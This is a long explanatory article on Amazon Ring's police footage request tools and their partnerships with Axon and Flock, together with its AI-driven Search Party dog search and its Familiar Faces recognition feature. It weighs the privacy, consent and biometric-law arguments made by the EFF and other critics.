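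Even so, asking owners was by far the most common way for police to seek Ring footage. Police sent about 2,000 requests a month through the tool, more than the number of search warrants Ring received in all of 2020.

### Ring's defence that owners could refuse

Ring responded to criticism of the tool by emphasizing customer choice, telling owners in its 2021 announcement that they had "total control" and that police would get nothing unless they chose to share it. Police could not see how many owners had received a request or which ones had declined, according to *Neighbors Public Safety Service* (2020), a fact sheet from Ring. This protected owners, because an officer could not hold a refusal against anyone without knowing about it. The auditors found no evidence that the requests were coercive, and suspected that a message on a phone is far less intimidating than an officer at the door.

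One police captain acknowledged that officers would go door to door asking for Ring footage when people did not respond online. Officers had no list of who had declined, but they could see doorbell cameras from the street. Other departments reportedly subsidised cameras on condition that residents hand over any footage police asked for, and one lent out Ring devices and kept ownership of the recordings. Residents in these schemes had little freedom to refuse, although Ring did not run the schemes and banned such conditions in its own donation programmes.

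The EFF accepts that people can share video voluntarily but wants limits on how police ask for it. It says police should have reasonable suspicion of a crime at a particular time and place before contacting a particular owner, publish statistics on their requests, and tell owners they have the right to refuse. It also wants police and courts to interpret consent narrowly. By the end of 2021, Ring's tool partly met these demands. Its requests were public and limited in time, and they made clear that nobody had to respond. But police could still send one request to everyone within half a square mile, which is the kind of blanket request the EFF wants to stop.

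Ring's defence that sharing was voluntary covers only the camera's owner. Guariglia agreed that owners had a choice, but told The Intercept that the footage would "only rarely portray the consenting user". The marchers in Los Angeles, for example, had no chance to refuse. The defence also doesn't apply to emergencies and warrants, when police can obtain footage even if the owner refuses.

### What ended in January 2024

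On 24 January 2024, Eric Kuhn, who ran Neighbors, announced that Ring was closing the request tool that week. He mentioned this near the end of *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post*, a post about new categories of video, and gave no specific reason. Police could still post safety tips and updates in the app, but could no longer use the tool to request and receive video there. The ABA Journal reported that police could still ask for footage in their posts, so they mainly lost a convenient way to collect it.

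In *Ring Announces It Will No Longer Facilitate Police Requests* (2024), the EFF called the decision "a victory in a long fight". It warned that police could still approach owners directly and advised owners to ask for a warrant. Ring continued to accept warrants, and its guidelines still allowed emergency disclosures in July 2026.

This makes the wording of the EFF's Super Bowl post misleading. The EFF wrote that Ring gave police warrantless access to people's footage, "a practice they claimed to cut off in 2024". Kuhn had said only that Ring was closing a tool. If the EFF means the videos that owners shared through that tool, Ring did end the practice, and "claimed" unfairly suggests that it didn't. If the EFF means videos that Ring hands over without asking the owner, Ring neither ended the practice nor said it had.

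The EFF's 2024 post praised the closure of the tool and separately raised doubts about emergencies. Its post two years later conflated the two, which weakened the EFF's case. A reader could easily conclude that Ring had promised to stop giving police video without a warrant, when it had made no such promise about the disclosures that owners cannot refuse.

In April 2025, Ring announced a partnership with the police supplier Axon that would let officers ask owners for footage again, as the EFF told its members in *Amazon Ring Is Back in the Mass Surveillance Game* (2025).

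## How police requests returned through Axon and Flock

Ring's partnership with Axon brought police requests back to Neighbors in September 2025, and Ring planned to make them available to many more departments through another supplier, Flock Safety. Axon, formerly called Taser, makes Taser stun guns, police body cameras and Axon Evidence, an online service for storing recordings and other evidence. Flock's best-known product is the automatic licence plate reader, a camera system that logs the plate, time and place of passing cars. Fortune (2026) explained that it alerts police when a car is on a "hot list".

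Axon and Flock are rivals. They stopped cooperating in early 2025 after a public quarrel, according to *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper by Stanley and Yu (2026) for the American Civil Liberties Union. Both now sell license plate readers, surveillance cameras and drones, and each wants to provide the "operating system" on which a police department runs. Axon introduced its own plate reader, Outpost, and its partnership with Ring on the same day, according to Police1's *Axon rolls out new ALPR cameras, Ring integration to boost real-time policing* (2025).

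### What Ring announced

Ring's partnership with Axon dates from 22 April 2025. In *Ring announces plans to work with Axon*, Siminoff (2025) promised a service called Community Requests, which would let police ask Ring owners for video through Axon's software. Ring began rolling it out in the United States on 4 September (Ring, 2025).

On 16 October, Ring (2025) announced that departments using FlockOS or Flock Nova would be able to send the same requests "in the coming months". The rules would be the same as for Axon's customers. Ring also planned to connect other suppliers later. About 5,000 local agencies work with Flock, according to *Ring's Flock breakup doesn't fix its real problem* (Tuohy, 2026).

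As Ring announced them, the deals with Axon and Flock offered police who were customers of either company a way to ask Ring users for footage. Neither deal would have let police search people's cameras or watch live video from them.

### How a Community Request works

In Siminoff's example, an investigator looking into a car theft opens Axon Evidence and draws a boundary on a map around the place where the car disappeared. The request must also include the type of incident, some details, the hours of footage wanted, the investigator's contact information and an investigation code.

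Someone then checks the request before it appears. WBUR (2025) reported, citing Ring, that Axon reviews officers' requests. But in its guide for police, *Community Request*, Ring directs complaints about rejected posts to its own moderation team. The guide bans requests about vague "suspicious activity". Police can't describe a suspect by race, height, age and sex alone. They must add two distinctive features, such as clothing or a means of transport. They can't edit or delete a request after publication.

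Ring owners inside the boundary see the post on Neighbors and get a notification and an email, unless they have turned these off. They have 60 days to respond. According to Ring's guide, *Getting started with Community Requests*, owners can search their recordings by typing a phrase such as "blue sedan", then pick the clips to share. Police don't learn who ignored the request or how many Ring cameras are in the area. People without a Ring camera can comment on the post or contact the investigator.

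A shared clip goes straight to Axon Evidence, and the investigator also receives the owner's home and email addresses. The owner cannot take the clip back, and the department that requested it controls who can open it. Ring's guide does not restrict further sharing, so the department could give the clip to another force or a federal agency if its own policy and the law allowed.

| | Request for Assistance (2021–2024) | Community Requests (since 2025) |
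| --- | --- | --- |
| How police send a request | Ring's own police service | Axon Evidence |
| Longest period of footage | 12 hours | No maximum in Ring's guides |
| Largest area | Half a square mile | No maximum in Ring's guides |
| What police learn about owners who share | Email and street address | Email and home address |
| What police learn about owners who don't | Nothing | Nothing |
| Where the video goes | The department's Ring account, for 30 days | Axon Evidence |

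The tools are very similar for an owner deciding whether to respond. Ring no longer publishes limits on the time and area a request can cover, though it may still enforce some. Siminoff wrote only that requests are "time-bound".

The change in storage means police may keep footage they would once have let expire. Under the old tool, they had to download a video to keep it, and often they didn't. Now every clip an owner shares goes into the police evidence system automatically, where it may stay for as long as the department keeps its evidence.

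Outsiders may also now find it harder to check what police ask for. Ring (2026) described every Community Request as "publicly posted and searchable", but according to Ring's guide for police, Ring posts requests only to residents of the chosen area, who can then share them with others. If the guide is right, a journalist in another city can't browse a department's requests, as anyone on Neighbors could from 2021.

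### What Axon adds

Axon's main contribution is a record that police can use in court. Axon Evidence can verify that a video is authentic, and Ring promises a "complete audit trail" of how and when police collected it. This is useful to defendants as well as prosecutors. But a record of how police collected a video doesn't show who watched it later, and Ring's guide describes no way for owners to see the record.

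The arrangement also gives another company custody of the video. Stanley and Yu report that Axon says it won't access data without "explicit authorization from the customer" and that only a small, monitored team of administrators has access. The customer is the police department, not the person whose doorbell recorded the video. Stanley and Yu worry that it would be almost impossible for outsiders to tell if Axon broke these promises, because a company that builds the software can also build hidden ways into it.

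They offer no example of Axon misusing Ring video. Their most concrete example involves Flock. In Dunwoody, Georgia, records obtained by a resident indicated that Flock employees had regularly watched live video from the company's cameras, including some in the gymnastics area of a Jewish community centre. The case resembles the FTC's allegations about Ring's own staff and shows why a supplier's written promise is weak protection by itself.

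### Did Ring reverse its reforms?

In July 2025, before Community Requests launched, Guariglia made the EFF's case against the Axon deal in a post accusing Ring of "rolling back many of the reforms" it had made. "Many" was too strong, because Ring still offered end-to-end encryption and nothing in the announcement brought back the old agreements in which police accepted Ring's secrecy clauses. But Ring did reverse one reform, the closure of the request tool, which the EFF had celebrated only 15 months before the deal.

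The post also warned that Ring was introducing a feature that would let police request live video from people's cameras. The EFF (2025) wrote more carefully in its newsletter that Ring was "reportedly exploring" live streaming with customers' permission. As of December 2026, Ring's guide to Community Requests covered only recorded clips.

Siminoff answered that people have always responded to police appeals for information and that Ring was offering "a much smarter way" to do it. Ring added that officers already go door to door asking for video, and compared the new tool to inviting people to an event online instead of calling each one. Axon (2025) promoted the service as a faster way to gather footage, though it said canvassing would always have a role.

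The comparison with knocking on doors is fair from an owner's point of view, because the owner can say no either way. But the EFF has long argued that the effort of going door to door limits how often police ask, and Ring promotes its system as removing that effort. It is hard to judge how much this has increased police requests, because neither Ring nor Axon seems to have published a count of Community Requests.

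### Immigration and abortion cases

In his most serious warning, Guariglia wrote that it was "easy to imagine" police using their renewed access to Ring footage to find people who had had abortions or to help with immigration enforcement. Police had already used Flock's plate readers for both purposes.

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched license plate readers across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), two members of the House of Representatives, cited the report in a letter to Flock that August.

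In a letter of 16 October 2025, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon accused Flock of deceiving its police customers by telling them that it gave the Department of Homeland Security no access. According to Wyden, Flock had since confirmed that it gave access to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the Secret Service and the Navy's criminal investigators in a pilot that year. 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* notes that HSI is part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). CBP ran about 200 searches and HSI about 175 before the pilot ended, Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2025) reported. Ring announced its partnership with Flock on the day of Wyden's letter.

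Flock replied that credible allegations of abuse were statistically negligible across the 6,000 communities using its devices (Hansen-White, 2025). That doesn't answer Wyden's complaint about the pilot, because Flock itself had given the agencies access, though it may be a reasonable defence against complaints about individual officers.

All these searches were of Flock's data. No public evidence seems to show immigration officers obtaining a Ring video through Community Requests.

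"Ring has no partnership with ICE," spokesperson Yassi Yarger told The Verge (2026) in January, when campaigners on TikTok and Bluesky were urging people to get rid of their cameras. Ring also told Wirecutter, a product review site, that ICE cannot start a Community Request. IBTimes UK's *Can ICE Access Ring Cameras and Track People Using AI?* reports that Ring acknowledged in the same statement that it may receive binding legal demands. Federal agents with a valid warrant can therefore demand footage from Ring without a Community Request.

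Critics are more concerned about indirect access. Tuohy reported their fear that ICE could reach Ring footage through police departments that have signed 287(g) agreements, under which local officers carry out some immigration duties for ICE. Tuohy also noted that 404 Media had found such agreements giving ICE "side-door access" to Flock's plate readers. Ring requires each department to make requests only for its own investigations. This forbids requests on ICE's behalf, but Ring would struggle to detect one from a short post and an investigation code. The rule also doesn't stop police from collecting a clip for a burglary case and later passing it on.

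Axon's government work has added to the suspicion. Tuohy counted more than 70 contracts between Axon and Homeland Security, worth over $96 million between 2003 and 2024, and noted that a former Axon executive, Ronald Vitiello, had served as acting director of ICE. The contracts average less than $5 million a year and cover equipment and software. They don't show that federal agents can open evidence that a local department keeps with Axon. The number of contracts is a poor guide to who can see a company's data, since Flock says it has none with Homeland Security and yet gave the department's agencies access.

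### The end of the Flock deal

Ring and Flock cancelled their integration on 12 February 2026, four days after the Super Bowl, and gave different reasons. Ring said a review had found that the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". In *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026), Flock Safety attributed the decision to months of discussion with customers, public officials and communities about accountability and lawful use. In its blog post, *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026), Flock said only that the decision would let both companies best serve their customers and communities.

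Neither company's blog post mentions the advertisement. Tuohy thought it "clear to everyone" that Amazon had given in to public pressure, and cited Peakmetrics research that found almost 50% negative sentiment about the advertisement. Markey (2026) called the decision "an important step" and mentioned the backlash and his own years of oversight. The timing makes public pressure the most likely explanation, although no internal document has confirmed it.

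Ending the Flock partnership was an odd concession because the commercial had nothing to do with Flock, as the Associated Press pointed out in Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). But Flock was already unpopular for other reasons. By the following week, more than two dozen cities had switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled contracts, according to Fight for the Future's *Notorious Surveillance Company Amazon Cancels Ring-Flock Partnership* (2026). Ring could drop Flock without changing any product it had launched.

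Both companies say that no Ring customer's video went to Flock, because the integration never launched. Ring had told The Verge in January, before the backlash, that the integration was not yet live.

### Ring's example from Brown University

In its cancellation statement, Ring defended Community Requests by citing the shooting at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, where a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people on 13 December 2025. According to Ring, seven neighbours shared 168 videos "within hours" after police published a request. Ring said that one of the videos revealed a "new key witness", which helped police find the suspect's car and solve the case.

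Ring footage plays a smaller part in the police account. In the Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026), a detective says FBI investigators used two Ring camera images to estimate the suspect's height at 5 feet 7 to 5 feet 9. But the lead on the car came from Reddit. On 16 December an anonymous tipster told police about a post there describing a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Investigators went back through their surveillance footage and found a matching car.

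The next day police released pictures of an unidentified man who had spoken to the suspect before the shooting. He came forward that evening and turned out to have written the Reddit post. He is probably Ring's "key witness". Police found the footage of him while canvassing the neighbourhood, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), which did not identify the make of camera. A Ring video may well have helped police find him, but they already had his description of the car.

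Once investigators knew which car to look for, Flock's plate reader records also helped them trace its movements and identify the man who had rented it (Ocean State Media, *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps*, 2026).

Ring's strongest claim was that neighbours who shared footage played "a crucial role in neutralizing the threat". Police found the suspect dead from a self-inflicted gunshot wound in a New Hampshire storage unit on 18 December. The case shows why people might want to share video with police, but it is weak evidence that Community Requests solved the crime, and it can't settle the EFF's worry about more routine or political investigations.

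### Axon's role by December 2026

The cancellation did not change Community Requests. According to Ring's guide for owners in December 2026, police still needed an Axon Evidence account, and the guide mentioned no other supplier. Tuohy argued in February that if Ring had dropped Flock because of Flock's ties to ICE, it should drop Axon too.

Tuohy was also concerned about Fusus, a platform Axon bought in 2024. It combines live data from cameras, drones and other sensors, and Axon markets it to CBP. In 2023 it could reportedly take in live video from private cameras if their owners paid for extra hardware. Ring has not announced any connection to Fusus, so for now the concern is about what Axon could build.

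Axon has meanwhile moved further into license plate readers, which are Flock's business. In September, *Is Your City Using Axon License Plate Cameras?* (Cox, 2026) announced that 404 Media was filing public records requests around the country to find out how police use Axon's readers. Anyone who objected to Ring working with a plate reader company now has much the same reason to object to Axon.

In October 2026 the digital rights group Fight for the Future advised everyone in the United States to turn off their Ring cameras for Halloween, to avoid "complicity with ICE surveillance". Its advisory, *Ring = ICE*, acknowledges that the Flock deal ended and bases its continuing concern partly on Axon's ties to CBP. The group cites no case of ICE obtaining a Ring video, so the title claims far more than the evidence supports. The advisory also says the Flock partnership made "every doorbell and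 porch a tool of ICE surveillance", although the integration never operated.

The practical advice is sounder, because agencies cannot obtain footage that was never recorded. Fight for the Future recommends end-to-end encryption for people who want to keep their cameras on. It welcomed Ring's new default encryption as "a victory" but warned that police could still request footage from Ring during the 24 hours that the company holds the key.

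## How Search Party searches neighbours' cameras

When police send a Community Request, camera owners look through their own recordings and decide what to share. With Search Party, Ring's software searches the recordings first and prompts the owner for a decision only if it finds a possible match. The steps below come from Ring's help article, *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, and the feature's main page, *Be a hero in your neighborhood*.

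1. Someone whose dog is missing posts a photo and description in the Ring app, which then offers to start a Search Party. They need no Ring camera and no subscription.
2. Ring's software checks recordings from outdoor cameras near that person's home for a dog that looks like the one in the photo.
3. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets an alert with the photo of the missing dog and the footage from their own camera.
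4. The camera's owner can ignore the alert, call the dog's owner, or share the clip and its location with one tap.
5. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner confirms that they are still looking.

Sharing a clip makes it more public than the advertisement implied. Ring posts the video as a comment on the lost dog post, where neighbours can see it. Ring spokesperson Yassi Yarger told The Verge that Search Party footage is not part of Community Requests, so police can't ask for it through that tool. But an officer who lives nearby could presumably see the clip in the app.

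Ring is precise about which cameras can take part and vague about how far a search reaches.

| | What Ring states |
| --- | --- |
| Search area | "Around a pet owner's home location", with no distance |
| How far back the search goes | Saved video, with no number of hours or days |
| How long a search lasts | "A few hours", renewable |
| Eligible cameras | All doorbells and outdoor cameras; Stick Up Cam and Outdoor Cam models only if the owner has set them as outdoor |
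| Subscription | Not needed to start a search, but needed for a camera's footage to be searchable |

Ring doesn't say how far a search can reach, which matters because dogs can travel a long way. Lainey, a dog from Surprise, Arizona, got about a mile and a half from home, according to Ring's *How Search Party for Dogs Is Reuniting Pets with Their Owners* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about seven square miles, 14 times the largest area police could cover with one request under Ring's old tool. Ring may search a much smaller area.

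Ring also hasn't published how many hours of footage Search Party searches. *The “Search Party” Backfire* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site, describes the 180 days of footage that Ring can store as a "massive, retrospective, searchable database", and 180 days is the most Ring could search. Finding a dog that escaped this morning requires only the recordings made since then, and The Debrief's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Revealed How Comfortable—and Uncomfortable—We’ve Become With AI Surveillance* describes the software as scanning "recent footage".

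The subscription rule makes the network smaller than it appeared on the advertisement's map. Anyone can start a search for free, but it covers only the footage of paying customers, because Ring saves no video for those without a subscription.

To prevent misuse, Ring allows searches only around the pet owner's home, shows the posts to neighbours and restricts access for people it catches abusing the feature. Ring doesn't explain how it confirms the address of someone who has no Ring camera, or how it checks that the reported dog exists.

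### Consent to the scan and consent to share

Ring lets camera owners choose whether Search Party may scan their recordings for other people's dogs, but it doesn't ask them first and treats owners who have never opened the settings as having agreed. If a scan finds something, Ring asks the owner each time whether to share the clip.

In *Ring's new Search Party feature is on by default*, written the week Ring announced the feature, a reviewer for The Verge found that Ring had enrolled all of her own cameras. Siminoff had told customers by email that they could "always turn off Search Party". Ring calls the enrolled cameras "participating", which makes it sound as if their owners volunteered.

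Opting out takes a few taps in the app's Control Center. The Minnesota article calls this a "multi-step process", while Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* calls it "fairly easy". It is easy for people who know the setting exists, but only the account's owner can change it. Someone with shared access to the camera, such as a partner or housemate, gets the alerts and can share clips but cannot stop the scans.

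The EFF objects to the scan, but Ring's defence is about sharing. After 404 Media published Siminoff's leaked email about the feature, Ring again stressed that camera owners decide whether to share footage, Android Authority reported. Siminoff had told The Verge, "We don't want data escaping people's environment without them knowing." That should reassure anyone who fears that strangers can watch their camera, but it doesn't explain why Ring didn't ask before searching.

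The Verge's reviewer thought the default setting was "more about consent than privacy". Ring's servers already analysed her footage to tell her when a package or a person arrived, and a search for a dog works in much the same way, but she had asked for the package alerts. She is right that the scan itself reveals little, because neighbours learn nothing about the household if the software finds no match. But with Search Party, a stranger without a camera can now start a search of someone else's recordings.

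Turning Search Party on by default has a practical justification, since a search works better with more cameras and few people change their settings. If owners had to turn it on themselves, and as few did so as turned on two-factor authentication in 2019, it would find almost no dogs. But Ring could have asked every owner to choose yes or no the next time they opened the app. That would have enrolled many more cameras than an opt-in switch in a menu, and each owner would have made the decision. The reviewer kept the feature on but still thought Ring should have asked.

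### How software matches a dog to a photo

Ring does not appear to have published a technical description of its matching software. According to The Debrief, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote on X that the company had trained the software on "tens of thousands of dog videos" to recognise breeds, sizes, fur patterns and unique marks. Most image matching systems work in roughly the same way, and Ring's probably does too.

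The software first finds the parts of a recording that contain a dog. A model then turns each picture of a dog into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Engineers train the model to produce similar lists for pictures of the same dog and different lists for pictures of different dogs. To search for a missing dog, the software turns the posted photo into a list and measures how far it is from the lists for the dogs on camera. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the software reports a match.

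In an invented example with three numbers per picture, the photo of the missing dog, Milo, gives the list 8, 2, 5. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and no single number stands for something as simple as colour.

| Picture from a camera | List | Distance from Milo's photo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milo in daylight | 7, 2, 6 | 1.4 |
| Another dog of the same breed | 8, 3, 5 | 1.0 |
| Milo at dusk, half hidden by a hedge | 5, 2, 8 | 4.2 |
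| A black poodle | 2, 9, 4 | 9.3 |

With a threshold of 2, the software correctly reports Milo in daylight and ignores the poodle, but it wrongly reports the other dog and misses Milo at dusk. If the threshold were raised to 5, the software would report Milo at dusk, but it would also report more dogs that merely look like him. Any threshold produces some false positives or missed matches.

A match is therefore a score that has passed a cut-off, and Ring's alert is suitably cautious: "Your camera may have spotted a missing dog!" Ring has published no error rates for its matches.

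Siminoff told GeekWire that Ring could not have built Search Party at a reasonable cost even two years earlier. In a system like this, most of the computation goes into running the model on the video, and comparing the resulting lists takes very little. If Ring kept a list for every dog its cameras recorded, each later search would cost Ring almost nothing. Ring has not disclosed whether it keeps these lists.

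### How false alerts grow with the number of cameras

A low error rate can still produce many false alerts when a search covers many cameras. Suppose, for illustration, that each camera has recorded five different dogs in the hours being searched, and that the software wrongly matches one dog in a hundred.

| Cameras searched | Dogs compared | Expected false alerts | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
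| 10 | 50 | 0.5 | About 40% |
| 100 | 500 | 5 | About 99% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 | Nearly 100% |

The last column assumes errors are independent. In practice they would cluster, because one lookalike on a long walk could set off alerts on every camera it passed.

Now suppose the missing dog walked past three of the 100 nearest cameras and the software recognised it on two of them. Searching those 100 cameras would produce about seven alerts, two of them correct. Widening the search to 1,000 cameras would produce about 52 alerts, but still only two correct ones if the dog had stayed close to home. The extra cameras help only if the dog has wandered into their area. Privacy aside, this is a good reason to keep searches short and local.

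Most false alerts in a search for a lost dog do little harm, because the camera's owner compares two pictures and dismisses the alert, and nobody else sees the footage. But if the owner also mistakes the dog for the missing one, they could post a video of a neighbour walking their own dog, with the location, under an appeal for the missing dog. The neighbour would not have agreed to this and might have to convince people that they hadn't stolen the dog.

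### How many dogs Search Party has found

Jassy said in February that Search Party had reunited 99 dogs with their owners in 90 days, which fits Ring's claim of more than a dog a day. Engadget compared the 99 dogs with the roughly ten million pets that go missing in America each year and calculated "around a 0.005 percent success rate". That is close to the annual proportion, since at that pace Search Party would find about 400 dogs a year, or 0.004% of ten million. But the proportion is not a success rate, because most of those pets' owners never started a Search Party search.

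Ring doesn't explain what it counts as a reunion, and its own success stories make this hard to guess. Its February blog post tells three of them, and none mentions an alert from the AI:

- Lainey's owner, Kurt, posted in the app and kept searching by car. A neighbour then contacted him with a sighting.
- Nyx's owner posted in the app, and a neighbour commented that someone had appeared on their Ring camera with a dog like Nyx.
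- A neighbour told Truffle's owner where they had seen him. She found nothing there, but he turned up in the same area after the neighbour called again the next morning.

People could have found all three dogs through an ordinary lost pet post, without AI. However, AARP, the American organisation for older people, reported that a couple of Lainey's neighbours received alerts and contacted her owner, although Lainey had gone by the time he arrived. In Amazon's announcement, a Florida camera owner named Chris describes an alert that helped return a dog. He said it was useful because people who don't read the neighbourhood posts have no reason to check their cameras "every time something runs past the front".

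So the alerts work at least some of the time. To show how much they add, Ring would have to compare dogs whose owners started a Search Party with dogs whose owners only posted a photo. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 99 dogs behind "more than a dog a day" would have come home anyway. It would also help to know how many alerts Ring sends and how many of them camera owners reject.

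### Video Search and Fire Watch

Ring offers two other AI searches, which differ in whose footage they cover. Video Search, the typed search that owners can use to find clips for police, covers only one account and finds only what the owner could have found by watching the video. But Ring's servers must be able to read the footage, which is why Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* lists AI video search among the features that end-to-end encryption disables.

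Fire Watch, like Search Party, covers many people's cameras at once, and Ring turns it on by default. When Watch Duty, a non-profit that monitors wildfires, reports a fire, it sends Ring the location, and Ring marks out a search area. Subscribers' outdoor cameras inside the area then start checking for flames and smoke. Owners can also choose to send Watch Duty regular still images, along with the camera's location and the time of each picture. Watch Duty may publish these on its public map.

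Fire Watch is less worrying than Search Party as a precedent for surveillance. It looks for any smoke or flames, while Search Party looks for one particular animal. A member of the public can't start Fire Watch, and it ends when the fire is out. Ring also sets clearer limits on it. Owners must agree for each fire before sharing images, and sharing stops after 24 hours unless they extend it. Ring warns that the software can miss fires and report false ones, but its help article has no similar warning about searches for dogs. The EFF's post mentions Fire Watch only in its instructions for switching it off.

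### What has changed since February 2026

Despite the backlash, Search Party was still on by default in April, two months after the game, according to the Minnesota article. On a later version of its main page, with more success stories, Ring still tells owners that they can "opt out". It also repeats its claim of "over a dog a day", so it has given no sign that opening the feature to people without cameras increased the number of dogs found.

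ChannelNews' *Ring's New Pet-Finding Tech*, written before Search Party launched, reported that Ring planned to add support for cats and other pets in 2026. Ring does not appear to have announced this support by December.

The main change is that Ring has taken the feature abroad. In September it announced that Neighbors would open in Britain, spelled Neighbours, on 21 October (Eastern Eye, *Amazon’s Ring Takes Aim at Neighbourhood WhatsApp Groups*, 2026). The launch was to include Search Party for Dogs, with "participating Ring camera owners" helping in the searches (Wilmot, *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates*, 2026). In the United States, owners count as participating unless they opt out, so the phrase doesn't show whether Ring asks British owners first.

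## Face recognition and the step from dogs to people

Search Party looks for dogs, but Ring's Familiar Faces feature, launched in December 2025, recognises people. It compares faces on camera with those the camera's owner has saved. When it finds a match, the owner's alert reads "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". Familiar Faces works within one customer's account, while Search Party covers a neighbourhood. The EFF's main prediction is that Ring will combine the two, so that someone could search the neighbours' cameras for a person.

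### How Familiar Faces works

The steps below come from Ring's help page *Familiar Faces* and the EFF's account of how companies usually turn a face into data.

1. The account owner turns the feature on in the Ring app. It is off by default and requires a Ring Pro plan or a similar subscription.
2. Someone comes within range with their face clearly visible, and Ring's software detects the face.
3. Ring's servers measure the face and convert the measurements into a series of numbers, called a template or faceprint.
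4. The software compares this faceprint with the ones in the account's library, which holds up to 50 profiles.
5. If one matches, Ring puts that person's name on the alert and the recording. If none does, Ring adds the person to the library as a "New Face", and the owner can name them.

The owner can then filter the camera's history by name and see every saved video of a person, such as the cleaner or a daughter's boyfriend. Ring tells owners to notify the people whose faces they save, but describes no way of checking that they do.

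The feature recognises faces only at short range, up to 9 to 13 feet (3 to 4 metres) on Ring's sharper 2K and 4K cameras and about 6 feet on its older ones. The EFF wrote in November 2025 that it would scan everyone who approaches the camera, including postal workers and children selling cookies, and "maybe even some people passing on the sidewalk". The EFF was right to say "maybe", because at 13 feet a doorbell will miss most people on the pavement unless the house stands almost on the street. It will most often scan people whose work takes them to other people's doors.

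Ring deletes an unnamed face if its cameras don't recognise it again for 30 days. The EFF's figure of up to six months was fair at the time, because Ring (2025) had told the group in writing that deletion depended on the customer's video storage period, which runs from 30 to 180 days. Ring had settled on 30 days by the time it published its launch announcement, *Introducing Familiar Faces*.

The 30-day limit on unnamed faces protects someone who visits once. But a courier who delivers every week restarts the 30 days each time, so Ring could keep his faceprint for years without anyone naming him. The owner can delete the courier's profile, but the software will add him again as a New Face on his next visit. Ring describes no setting that makes a camera ignore a particular person, and no way for the courier to ask for one. Named faces have no 30-day limit. Ring deletes the whole library only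 when the cameras have recognised nobody in it for 180 days.

Familiar Faces is available in the United States and Canada, except in Illinois, Texas, Quebec and Portland, Oregon. Ring attributes these exceptions to "specific legislation". Customers in Britain can also turn it on, according to Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces*.

### The EFF's legal argument

A month before the launch, the EFF argued that Familiar Faces could break several states' biometric privacy laws. The software has to take a visitor's faceprint to check whether the visitor is on the owner's list, and many state laws require a company to get the person's consent first. Ring has no practical way to ask everyone who walks up to a customer's door, so it would take some faceprints unlawfully.

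Ring's own description of the feature confirms the first step, and the last step is hard to dispute. The main disagreement is over who must ask for consent. When the EFF raised this with Ring, the company answered that customers "are expected to use our products and features in accordance with law" and that a message in the app reminds them. The EFF responded that Amazon itself collects, processes and stores the data, and so could have its own duty to get consent.

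The EFF has the stronger argument here. In Colorado, for example, it says the duty falls on a company that decides, jointly with others, why and how to process biometric data. A homeowner decides whether to turn on Familiar Faces, but Ring decided how to measure a face, where to keep the result and when to delete it. The EFF reads Maryland law as essentially barring such a company from processing bystanders' biometric data.

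Ring nevertheless offers the feature in both states. The EFF counts at least 16 states with general privacy laws that often require consent for sensitive data, but complains that many of them leave enforcement entirely to state regulators. Illinois lets individuals sue, and Texas has brought very expensive cases, so Ring seems to have avoided the states where someone was most likely to enforce the law. Washington, Amazon's home state, doesn't fit this pattern. A 2023 law there lets individuals sue over biometric data, according to the EFF, yet Ring hasn't excluded the state.

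For the EFF, Ring's absence from Illinois and Texas "strongly" suggests that the feature could not survive legal scrutiny there. It certainly suggests that Ring thought the risk too high, which is a weaker point, since companies also avoid lawsuits they expect to win. The EFF's other evidence is a series of settlements:

| Company | State | Payment | What the case was about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
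| Google | Texas | $1.375 billion | Several complaints, including Nest cameras that captured the faces of passers-by |
| Facebook | Illinois | $650 million | Scanning faces in photos to suggest whom to tag |
| Meta, Facebook's owner | Texas | $1.4 billion | A similar claim |

The Google case is the closest to Ring's because it also involved home cameras and people who had never agreed to anything. But these cases ended in settlements, which don't decide questions of law. They show how much a company may pay to avoid a ruling, but not whether a doorbell company must get each visitor's consent.

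### The Illinois law and a courier at the door

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known biometric privacy law in the United States. If Ring offered Familiar Faces in Chicago, a courier might deliver a parcel to a house that used it.

| Element | What the Illinois law provides | The courier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometric identifier | A scan of face geometry is one; a photograph is not | The video alone would not count, but a faceprint taken from it probably would |
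| Who must comply | Any private company or individual that collects or obtains the identifier | Ring, and possibly the homeowner |
| Notice | The collector must first tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long | Ring informs the homeowner, not the courier |
| Written release | The person must agree in writing; since 2024 an electronic signature is enough | The courier has signed nothing |
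| Damages | $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the actual loss if greater | One award against Ring, however many times he calls |

Ring could not meet the Illinois law's requirement for a written release. A sufficiently detailed sign by the door might give the courier notice, but he would still have to sign a release before the camera scanned his face. Ring's reminders to homeowners would not meet that requirement either. The law also applies to individuals, so a homeowner might be liable too, but that would not excuse Ring.

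The potential damages explain why a company would rather stay out of Illinois. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that people can sue over the violation itself without proving further harm. If Ring took faceprints from 100,000 people there without a release, and a court found it merely negligent, the damages would come to $100 million.

Ring might argue that the homeowner holds the faceprint, since it promises that face data "stays private to your account". When Apple made a related argument, a judge held on 30 September 2026 that encrypted data in Apple's cloud still counts as Apple's under the Illinois law, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026).

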